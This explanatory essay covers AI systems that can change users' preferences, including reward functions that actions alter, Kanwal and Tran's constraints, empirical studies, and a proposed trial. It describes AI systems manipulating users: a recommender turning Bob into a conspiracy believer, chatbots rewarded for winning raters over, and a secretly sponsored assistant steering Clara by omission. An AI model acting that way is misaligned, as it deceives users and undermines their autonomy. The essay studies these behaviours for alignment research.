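Kosoy's equilibrium depends on what users believe about their own later judgement. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead consider an AI that already knows how every version of a person would rate every action, and what would turn one version into another. Even then, they find no satisfactory general rule for what the AI should aim for.

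### A reward function that actions can change

Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an AI takes an action in some state of the world, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The rule that assigns rewards never changes. In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the state also includes *θ*, the person's "cognitive state", and every *θ* has its own reward function, *R_θ*. When the AI takes action *a_t*, the probability of each possible next step is

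*T*(*s_{t+1}*, *θ_{t+1}* | *s_t*, *θ_t*, *a_t*)

so one action can change both the world, *s*, and the person who judges it. In the assistance game, *θ* also fixed what the human wanted, but nothing the robot did could alter it.

Carroll and colleagues use *θ* for everything that affects a person's ratings, including beliefs and moods. Their model therefore doesn't distinguish someone who has learned that a commute takes an hour from someone who has come to hate commuting.

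In the paper's main example, an AI can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Showing him the theories makes him a believer, and leaving him alone restores his original views. The original Bob rates a step at 10 if the AI leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him the theories. As a believer, he rates being left alone at −100 and being shown the theories at 100. Each version of Bob rates both steps of a plan, including any he would live through as the other version. The table shows both versions' scores for every two-step plan that begins with the original Bob.

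| Plan | Original Bob judges both steps (initial reward) | Believing Bob judges both steps | Bob as he ends up judges both steps (final reward) | Bob judges each step as he is when it starts (moment-by-moment reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone, leave alone | 10 + 10 = 20 | −200 | 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Leave alone, show | 10 − 100 = −90 | 0 | 0 | 10 − 100 = −90 |
| Show, leave alone | −100 + 10 = −90 | 0 | −90 | −100 − 100 = −200 |
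| Show, show | −100 − 100 = −200 | 200 | 200 | −100 + 100 = 0 |

The initial reward favours leaving Bob alone, and the final reward favours showing him the theories twice. The moment-by-moment reward also favours leaving him alone, by 20 to 0, but only because the example is short. With a third step, leaving him alone scores 30, while showing him the theories every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for a person who can change once and never change back. If the best achievable long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, the moment-by-moment reward favours causing the change whenever the AI plans far enough ahead.

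Moment-by-moment reward can even favour an action that every version of the person opposes. In another example, a person rates inaction 5 points above a nudge in both of two cognitive states, but gives everything 20 extra points in the state that follows a nudge. Inaction scores 5 + 5 = 10 over two steps, while a nudge followed by inaction scores 0 + 25 = 25.

The initial reward looks safe in Bob's case because he starts out as the version of himself that most readers would side with. If he started as a believer, the same objective would keep him one, and would turn him back if he began to doubt. It can also change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even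 though he would by then rate each step at −10.

No one can tell from the ratings which Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues assign the same ratings to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can leave her on the couch or nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, but energised Diana does, even for times when she is tired. Many people who would want the AI to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana, but a formula that uses only the ratings has to treat the two cases alike.

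### Which self each training method favours

Most training methods were not designed for preferences that change, but Carroll and colleagues argue that each one still favours what a person wants at some particular moment.

| Training method | Whose judgement counts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training a recommender to collect as many clicks as possible over time | The person at each moment | Each click comes from the person as they are at that point |
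| Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished answers | The person at the end | Raters judge an answer after it has had its effect on them |
| Learning a reward model, then training an agent on it over long interactions | The person at the start | The reward model stays as it was when the person supplied the data |
| Choosing each recommendation only for its immediate click | The person now | Later reactions don't enter the calculation |

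The reward model in the third row could be learned from a GATE interview or by watching the person act. The second row helps explain why chatbots flatter people. If only the rater's final opinion counts, a chatbot can get as high a reward by winning the rater over as by writing a better answer.

These matches are approximate. They assume that the system can work out a person's cognitive state from its data, and that people in the same state respond to influence in the same way. If those assumptions fail, the learned reward function arbitrarily mixes different people and moments. Ordinary chatbot training fits the last row equally well if each whole answer, rather than each word, counts as one step.

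Limiting a system to planning one step ahead rules out slow campaigns of influence but not quick ones. Clickbait gets the click immediately, and the loss of trust comes later. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, based on how each was predicted to affect the length of the whole viewing session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a system on its own results, it can end up making the same choices as one that plans for the long term.

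### No worse than doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find fault with all of them. The most cautious is their own proposal, ParetoUD. It allows a plan only if the plan scores at least as well as the AI doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. From the allowed plans, the AI chooses one that it couldn't improve under one of these reward functions without making it worse under another.

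In Bob's case, only leaving him alone qualifies, because the original Bob gives every other plan a negative score. The believing Bob would gain at least 200 points from any other plan, but he can't overrule the original Bob's veto.

Inaction always passes the first test because it can't be worse than itself. Any other plan needs the approval of every self the AI could bring about, including selves that the plan itself would never produce. An AI that can change people in more ways is therefore allowed to do less for them. For example, a tutor that could turn a student into someone who hates learning would need that hypothetical student's approval for every lesson.

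In four of the five examples for which Carroll and colleagues list results, the rule picks the default action, so Diana, for instance, stays on the couch. In the fifth, a man drinks too little water, and the AI can get him to drink more by making him anxious about dehydration. The rule allows this because none of his possible selves rates it below inaction, but their agreement doesn't make the method a good one. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

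The rule does recommend that the AI act in the case of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI could talk Taylor into either career, and the undecided Taylor, the Taylor who became a cook and the Taylor who became a teacher would all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. But the cook would prefer cooking and the teacher would prefer teaching, so the rule can't choose between the careers, and the AI's arbitrary choice would determine which one Taylor takes up.

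The rule also needs a definition of doing nothing. This is easy enough to define for a trainer that can stay silent, but much harder for an assistant that someone has just asked for advice, because refusing to answer could also influence that person.

### Governing influence instead of avoiding it

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want and that this isn't bad in itself. They think ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, but they go too far in saying that inaction always satisfies it. In Taylor's case, inaction fails ParetoUD's requirement that no self could do better without another doing worse.

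Their model keeps beliefs separate from preferences. At each step, the world *x*, the person's preferences *θ* and their beliefs *b* change together:

(*x_{t+1}*, *θ_{t+1}*, *b_{t+1}*) ~ *P*( · | *x_t*, *θ_t*, *b_t*, *a_t*, *m_t*)

The symbol ~ means that chance plays a part, with probabilities that depend on everything after the bar. Preferences have four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of someone's identity, and abstract values.

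The AI's action is *a*, and *m* is the design of the interaction, such as how the system presents information and asks for answers. In the two-job example, recommending Job A is an action, while showing salaries before commutes is part of the design. The design alone can reverse a preference, as it did in the casino experiments. Researchers could vary the design while keeping the recommendations the same, or the reverse, to see how much each changes a person's preferences.

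The separation is less clear for a chatbot, which frames things anew in every message. Kanwal and Tran first say that designers and institutions set *m*, but later call for algorithms that plan the action and the interaction together.

The system tries to increase the person's well-being over the whole interaction, but it can only estimate that well-being from what they say and do. Five constraints limit how it may pursue this goal. Kanwal and Tran present them as one reasonable set among others, and think that systems with more influence over people should meet stricter requirements.

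### One conversation under five constraints

Suppose the person choosing between the two jobs talks to an assistant for three turns. Job A's commute really takes an hour.

| Turn | What the assistant does | Believed commute for Job A | Cost of a minute | Preferred job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 20 minutes | 0.5 points | A |
| 1 | Shows them the timetable | 60 minutes | 0.5 points | B |
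| 2 | Asks what they could do on the train, and they say they would read | 60 minutes | 0.45 points | B |
| 3 | Shows how soon the extra pay would cover a deposit on a flat | 60 minutes | 0.3 points | A |

At the end, Job A scores 20 − 18 = 2 and Job B scores −3.

Epistemic integrity is the constraint on factual beliefs. For every belief that affects the person's preferences,

expected error at *t* + 1 ≤ error at *t*

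The timetable reduces the error about the commute from 40 minutes to zero, and the later turns don't increase it, so the conversation passes. Kanwal and Tran report that, in their earlier research, correcting students' mistaken theories changed the students' educational preferences. The constraint doesn't apply to moral disagreements. It also wouldn't catch harm by omission, because staying silent doesn't increase anyone's error.

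Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences:

sum over all turns of *γ^t* × (disagreement between layers at turn *t*) ≤ *ε*

The factor *γ* can make later conflict count for less, and *ε* is the most conflict the system may cause. Suppose this person's goal of buying a flat favours Job A, while their commitment to having dinner with their children favours Job B. The assistant could reduce the conflict by finding a cheaper flat, or by persuading the person that family dinners don't matter much. Kanwal and Tran would prefer the goal to change rather than the deeper commitment, but the distances they suggest for measuring disagreement treat both layers the same way, so both solutions could score equally well.

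For bounded influence, the system compares the person's expected preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor:

gap at *t* = distance between (average *θ_t* with the system) and (average *θ_t* under the baseline)

The gap must stay below one limit at every turn, and its sum over all turns must stay below another. If the person would have kept to 0.5 points without the assistant, the gaps are 0, 0.05 and 0.2, which add up to 0.25. A per-turn limit of 0.1 would forbid the third turn, but a per-turn limit of 0.25 would allow it.

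Kanwal and Tran intend the limit per turn to control how fast preferences change, but the gap measures how far the person has moved since the start. A sudden shift of 0.09 would stay within a limit of 0.1, while a change of 0.01 per turn would exceed it by the eleventh turn. The total also keeps growing for as long as a change lasts, so a valuable lasting change uses up more of the allowance than a harmful one that soon fades. And because the formula compares averages, a system that was equally likely to make someone love or hate trains could have a gap of zero. GATE's check for shifting preferences had the same weakness.

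Reflective endorsement looks back from the last turn, *T*:

dissatisfaction with the whole interaction, judged by *θ_T* ≤ *ε*

The person now prefers Job A and has no complaint, so the conversation meets this constraint. If the assistant had persuaded them to accept Job A while each minute of commuting still lowered a job's score by 0.5 points, they would have been 5 points worse off than with Job B and might have regretted it. The assistant can therefore meet the constraint by changing the person's mind about commuting instead of changing its recommendation.

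The last constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, has no formula. The less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it should protect their ability to choose differently later. In the job example, the assistant might suggest that the person ask both employers for another week before accepting either offer.

### Whether the other constraints protect the earlier self

Reflective endorsement relies on the person's final self, which the system may have shaped. Relying on the final reward has the same problem in Bob's case. The evidence constraint would prevent much of the damage in his case, because the theories he comes to believe are presumably false. It doesn't help with the assistant in the job example, which told no lies.

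Bounded influence offers more protection, because it doesn't depend on whether the final self is content. However, it limits the size of a change whether or not the person welcomes it. Someone who wanted help to mind their commute less could reach the limit too soon, while a small push within the limit could settle a close decision. Job A beats Job B whenever a person subtracts less than 0.4 points per minute of commuting, so moving someone from 0.41 to 0.39 is enough to change which job they take.

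The protection also depends on the baseline. If someone is already addicted to a gambling app after years of use, a system that keeps them close to their expected path will satisfy the limit but leave them addicted. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline fails in cases such as addiction and discrimination, where intervening may be necessary to restore a person's agency.

Relying on inner coherence as a limit can make matters worse, because someone whom a system has thoroughly converted may feel no conflict. Preserving the person's empowerment would help by leaving them able to reverse the change, but this matters most when the system is uncertain about their preferences. A system that made those preferences simpler and firmer would have less reason to be uncertain, so the protection would weaken as the system's influence grew.

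The other constraints therefore solve only part of the problem, because none of them requires the system to respect what the person wanted before the conversation. The person could have told the assistant at the start that they wanted help with the facts but not with how much they should mind commuting, and the same conversation could still have met all five constraints.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges would fill this gap. It requires people to judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. Carroll and colleagues describe the first part of ParetoUD as a generalisation of this test, so adding the test would restore some of ParetoUD's caution. It would be less strict than ParetoUD, though, because it would not count the judgments of selves that never come into existence.

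### Estimating the quantities

The constraints can't yet be used to test a real system. Kanwal and Tran leave as open research questions how to divide preferences into layers, which baseline to use, where to set the limits, and how to measure conflict, regret, factual error and distance. There is no agreed way to estimate any of these quantities for a person in conversation. Work from 2026 covers parts of the problem.

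*SPASM* (2026) uses a measure similar to the one for bounded influence to check whether simulated characters stay consistent. It asks a character the same questions before and during a conversation, such as what motivates them at this stage of their life. It then converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, calculates how far it has moved from the original, and adds up the distances over time. Because the measure only compares answers with the character's earlier ones, it can't separate the AI's influence from changes that would have happened anyway. With real people, repeating the questions might itself change the answers.

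Two benchmarks test whether an assistant notices that a simulated user's preferences have changed. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) scripts the old and new preference, when the change happens and how openly the user signals it. About 10% of users never change, which shows whether an assistant infers changes that didn't happen. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) spreads hints of new, altered and abandoned preferences through a user's history. Noticing such changes could help a system estimate *θ*, but both benchmarks set the changes before the assistant says anything, so they can't measure how much an assistant changes a user's preferences.

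The closest attempt with real people is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. *Who's in Charge?* used language models to look for users who might form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't authentically their own, or act against their values. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the risk of each on four levels, from none to severe. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

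About one conversation in 2,000 showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. Most of these users went on believing it and expressed no regret, so they would probably pass a test of reflective endorsement but fail one of factual accuracy. By contrast, some people who sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written for them regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Asking people afterward whether they endorse a change can therefore catch some harms, but it works badly when the harm has changed how they see things.

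Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement. That is weak evidence that none occurred, because their method could detect one only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. It would miss anyone whose values had changed without their noticing.

Users' ratings wouldn't be a reliable measure of well-being. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. A system that estimated well-being from these ratings would tend to favour the kinds of conversation that the constraints are meant to prevent.

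## How to tell a better preference from a merely different one

Until someone can measure the quantities in Kanwal and Tran's constraints, researchers must use cruder tests of whether a changed preference is an improvement. They can check whether the person knows the relevant facts, gives the same answer later, and chooses in line with their own values. They can also check whether a differently worded conversation would have led to the same view, whether the person approves after learning how the AI worked, and whether the person is later glad of the choice.

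Someone an AI has steered could pass any of these tests. Suppose Clara is choosing between the two jobs from the earlier example. She knows that Job A's commute takes an hour, and she subtracts 0.5 points per minute, so she prefers Job B. She doesn't know that the company offering Job A is paying for her AI assistant. The assistant tells her nothing false. It talks about reading on the train and saving for a flat, but it never asks how she likes to spend her evenings. By the end she subtracts only 0.3 points per minute and prefers Job A.

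### Knowing the relevant facts

Researchers test knowledge by quizzing people on the options and comparing the scores of those who had help with the scores of those who didn't. The best evidence that help raises scores comes from patient decision aids, which set out the benefits and harms of each medical option and help patients work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), the latest review of these aids from the medical research network Cochrane, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. People who used an aid scored about 12 points out of 100 higher on knowledge than people who received usual care, and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. The reviewers have high confidence in both results.

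A quiz can test only the facts its author thought to include. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* looked at 86 earlier trials and found 59 uses of a knowledge questionnaire. In 36 of those uses, the researchers had written a new questionnaire for their own study. Clara would get full marks on a quiz about pay and travel times, because her assistant was accurate about both. She would lose marks only if the quiz covered something the assistant had left out, such as how late people at Job A usually work. Someone independent of the adviser should therefore write the quiz before the conversation and include the facts that count most against each option.

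### Giving the same answer later

A stability test repeats the question after a delay, which can detect temporary shifts in preferences. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008), 28 students rated features of a job, such as a long commute or a private office, and then chose between two imaginary offers. By the time they chose, they rated the features of their preferred job more highly than before and those of the other job less highly. A week later, their ratings were back to about where they had started. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shifts faded within 15 minutes.

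Someone who accepted a real job because of such a shift could soon find that the job no longer suited them. But the students had no reason to keep justifying their choice, because the researchers had told them that both companies had moved to another state. A person who had signed a contract might keep the new ratings for longer.

The test also needs a baseline, because people change their answers without any help, as they did in Boerstler and colleagues' study of kidney allocation.

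A stable preference can still come from manipulation. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which people received false feedback about their own answers to a political survey. Many then moved towards the views the feedback attributed to them. According to an account in Scientific American, the effects lasted up to a week and were larger when people had to argue for the planted view. The Hong Kong chatbot's effects on moral judgements also lasted at least two weeks. If Clara minds commuting just as little a month later, that shows only that the assistant's influence has lasted.

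### Choosing in line with stated values

A fit test compares what people choose with what they say matters to them. The Cochrane review found that patients with a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely as others to make an informed choice that matched their values. If 30 in 100 patients would make such a choice without an aid, about 53 would with one. This estimate comes from 21 trials with 9,377 people, and its certainty is only moderate.

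Part of that gain may be the gain in knowledge counted twice. The trials mostly used a measure that combines a patient's knowledge, attitude and actual choice, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' summary of the review.

The match between values and choices can also be circular. *Clarifying Values*, a meta-analysis of methods that help patients identify their priorities, found that these methods bring choices closer to stated values. Methods based on formal decision analysis seemed to work best, but the reviewers caution that these often show people how well each option fits the values they have just stated. People can then pick the option with the best score.

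*Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* describes a trial of one such method, in which people imagined choosing between surgery and a form of radiotherapy. The method improved the match but didn't make people feel clearer about their values. The researchers also devised their measure of the match after collecting the data. In *A systematic review of quantitative health preference methods to support value clarification*, van Til, Peay and Osman (2026) conclude that studies of such methods vary too much to show whether the methods generally improve decisions.

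Stated values can be a poor standard. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* reports a survey of about 800 patients on end-of-life care. The median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable with as little suffering as possible. Some ratings had almost no connection with the treatment patients wanted. It is more useful to ask a question that forces a trade-off, such as how much pay Clara would give up for a shorter journey.

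People's stated preferences also depend on when researchers ask about them. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004), Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak gave 80 students a choice between two similarly attractive job offers. They then made one job more appealing by placing it in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. When the company called Splendor had the lively location, 92% of students chose it. When it had the dull one, 72% chose the other company. Although the location had nothing to do with the commute, the office or the holidays, the students also changed their minds about how much these mattered, mostly in ways that favoured the job they had picked.

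Job A better fits the values Clara reports after the conversation, but Job B better fits the values she stated beforehand. Her earlier values aren't always the right standard, because someone who had thought carefully and decided that commuting mattered less could also prefer a job that fits their earlier values less well. Researchers need to measure values both before and after the conversation, and find out why when the results differ.

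### Reaching the same view by another route

Theories of rational choice assume what Slovic describes as invariance, meaning that a preference should not depend on how the options are described or how people are asked to choose. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to conversations that present the same material in a different order or in different words. Suppose 60% of those who hear about pay first choose Job A, compared with 40% of those who hear about the commute first. The order must then have decided the choice for at least one person in five. Equal percentages would not show that order had no effect, because shifts in opposite directions could cancel out.

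An assistant's style of questioning can shape how people think even if it never gives an opinion. In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) recruited 128 people facing a big decision, such as whether to change jobs, have a child or get divorced. Participants first wrote their thoughts alone and then talked to one of two AI agents for at least ten turns. Both agents used the same language model, and both were meant to broaden and deepen people's thinking without giving advice. Only one kept a profile of what the person had said so far.

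This adaptive agent sorts thoughts into three main categories. Internal thoughts concern feelings and personal values, external ones concern facts and circumstances, and experiential ones draw on the past. Each thought scores 1 point, plus 1 for each supporting detail. Suppose someone has written about pay and the commute, with three details between them, and has mentioned one worry. Their external thoughts score 5, their internal thoughts 1 and their experiential thoughts 0. The agent then either asks about the most neglected category, in this case past experience, or follows up on a thought with little detail. It chooses between the two partly at random.

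Among people who used the adaptive agent, 72% agreed that its questions had helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% of those who used the ordinary agent. The two groups were about equally likely to say that the questions had helped them elaborate (72% and 79%). People's language became mainly analytical with the ordinary agent, however they had started, while those using the adaptive agent used analytical, emotional and intuitive language more evenly.

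Some of this difference comes from the questions. The adaptive agent asked scripted questions about gut feelings, what the person's heart wanted and their past experiences. The researchers then counted past-tense verbs as a sign of intuition, so answering a question about the past would have raised the score.

Tarvirdians and colleagues also conclude that the adaptive agent preserved people's own styles of reasoning, but the evidence for this is weak. People who started out using emotional language used much less of it with either agent (the reported effect size was 1.14 for both). Regression to the mean would produce a drop like this, because the researchers grouped people by their first score.

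The two assistants in the experiment had the same aims and neither offered a view, but they got people to talk about their decisions in different terms. Participants didn't have to reach a decision, so the experiment can't show which assistant led to better ones.

An adviser's judgement can also depend on the order of a conversation. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 simulated conversations in which a user described a moral dilemma, gave one reason for and one reason against an action, and asked what to do. All four models tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro) changed their judgements in response to at least one irrelevant change.

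Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed a model's recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. When the reasons came in separate messages, the models tended to favour the later one. Giving both reasons in one message instead of two changed the recommendation in 10% to 24% of cases. The Gemini and GPT models also moved towards the user's stated view, by up to 6.5% of the scale on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. Small talk about the weather did not affect any of the four models.

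Some of the reversals may have been random, because the researchers didn't repeat each conversation to see how much a model's answer varied from one run to the next. But chance can't explain why the models consistently favoured the later reason. The models' shifts towards the user's view are harder to judge. They look like flattery when the question is whether to expose someone's wrongdoing, but an adviser on a choice between jobs ought to take the user's leanings into account.

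Clara could pass a test of order and wording, because her assistant would favour Job A in every version of the conversation. To detect that slant, researchers would have to compare her choice with those of similar people who had talked to an adviser with no stake in the outcome. An adviser that used the same language model might still share some of her assistant's biases.

### Approving after full disclosure

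Another test is to show people everything the AI did and ask whether they approve. This test of endorsement is stricter than Kanwal and Tran's constraint because the person judges the method as well as the result. Clara would need to see the assistant's instructions and her own answers from before the conversation, and to know who paid for the assistant and what it left out.

Researchers already disclose some of this for ethical reasons. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in which 992 people talked with an AI about relationships every day for five days. Afterwards, the researchers told every participant which version they had talked to and let them have their data deleted. A trial could also measure whether people's preferences change once they know.

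The record of earlier answers matters because people often fail to notice when someone misreports their views to them. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 118 people completed a political survey and then explained some of their answers, three of which the researchers had secretly reversed. Participants corrected only 58.4% of the reversals. If Clara's assistant told her that she had never much minded commuting, she might well believe it.

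Clara could pass this test even with full information. By the time she learns who paid for the assistant, she may already be attached to the flat and glad that the assistant persuaded her. Her approval would mean more if she had said before the conversation what kinds of influence she would accept.

She could also fail the test if Job A suited her, because anger at the company might put her off the job. Researchers could help separate these reactions by disclosing the information in two steps. They would first show her the considerations the assistant left out and ask her to choose again, and only then tell her who was paying. If she switched after the first step, the omissions had affected her choice, whereas if she switched only after the second, she was reacting to the company's secret role.

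### How things turn out

Later experience can reveal problems that nobody noticed during the conversation. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people use a browser extension for two weeks. The extension prompted them to rate a chatbot's answers on subjects such as homework, shopping and travel. If they later opened an email that seemed related, the extension showed them the conversation again and prompted them for new ratings. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

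Trust in the answer fell in 32 of these pairs and rose in 8. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. Another thought more highly of an answer after reading research papers. Trust was the only one of the five ratings in the main comparison that changed significantly (*p* = .045). This is weak evidence, since five independent tests would have roughly a one-in-five chance of producing at least one such result by luck. A related email doesn't prove that anyone had acted on the answer, and participants were reassessing the chatbot's answers, not their own preferences.

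Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a much larger trial in which people received advice about their own lives. They randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about their health, career or relationships, or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% of people said they had followed the AI's advice.

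The researchers detected no lasting benefit from the advice. The advice group's well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's straight after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice did report better well-being than people who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Giving the AI personal information about the user raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also slightly improved later well-being compared with unpersonalised advice, but not compared with talking about hobbies.

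These results don't show that the advice was bad. One conversation may have little effect on a person's overall well-being, and some good career decisions take years to bring benefits. There was also no comparison group without a conversation, and people reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice.

Regret is more closely tied to a particular choice, but it may be no more sensitive a measure. The Cochrane review found with high confidence that decision aids make no difference to regret, even though they improve knowledge and probably how well choices match patients' values. A patient may regret a well-informed choice because it turned out badly, or feel no regret about a badly informed one because they never found out what they missed.

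People can also be content because they misremember what they used to want. *Positive Illusions* (2005) describes two year-long studies of job-seeking graduating students. The students overestimated how consistent their preferences had been, and those who did so were happier with the outcome. Clara might similarly enjoy Job A for years, believe that she had always wanted it, and never learn how much she would have liked having her evenings free.

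### A trial that would combine the tests

A trial could find out which of these tests can distinguish steering from help by steering some people on purpose. It might recruit 1,200 people who each have two job offers and at least two weeks to reply, and randomly divide them into four groups of 300:

1. The first group talks to an assistant that has instructions to help people think and no preferred answer.
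2. The second group talks to the same assistant, but with secret instructions to favour one of the two jobs, which the researchers pick at random for each person. It must not say anything false.
3. The third group reads a fact sheet and writes about the decision for the same length of time, without AI.
4. The fourth group talks to a chatbot about hobbies.

The third group shows the effect of facts and time to think without an assistant. The fourth shows how much people's answers change just from thinking about a real decision and answering the same questions repeatedly. In each of the first three groups, half the people would start with the case for one job and half with the case for the other.

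| When | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Before the conversation | Preferred job, trade-offs between pay and travel time, quiz score, and what kinds of influence the person would accept |
| Straight after | Preferred job, trade-offs and quiz score |
| One week later | The same again, then preferred job after reading the strongest case for each offer, and once more after full disclosure |
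| Three months and one year later | Regret, well-being, and whether the person is still in the job |

Careers advisers who had no part in designing the assistant would write the quiz. Before answering either employer, participants would learn which group they had been in, so that nobody accepted a job because of steering they didn't know about. They would also agree in advance to use an assistant that might have a hidden aim. Knowing this might not spoil the experiment, since Costello and colleagues found that a warning hardly weakened an AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs.

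The main result would be the share of people in each group who still prefer the same job after reading both cases and learning how the AI worked. With 300 people per group, the trial could reliably detect a difference between, say, 90% in the first group and 80% in the second. Counting everyone, including those who never changed their minds, keeps the comparison fair.

The second group would also show how well the other tests detect this kind of steering. If its members did as well as the first group on the quiz, on stability and on fit with their values, the tests would be poor at detecting it. The researchers could measure the strength of the steering by checking how much more often people chose a job when the assistant secretly favoured it.

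The results after a year would be harder to interpret. Disclosure should undo much of the steering before anyone accepts a job, so the groups may end up making similar choices. The trial could still check whether people who kept their preference after disclosure regretted their choice less than people who switched, though these two sets of people might differ in other ways.

Before the trial, the researchers would need to publish what counts as success for the first assistant. One reasonable standard would be that its users know more than the hobby group, that their choices depend no more on order than those of the fact-sheet group, and that they keep their preferences after disclosure at least as often. The assistant should have to meet all three conditions, because if the results were averaged, a high quiz score could make up for choices that people abandon once they know how the assistant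 worked.
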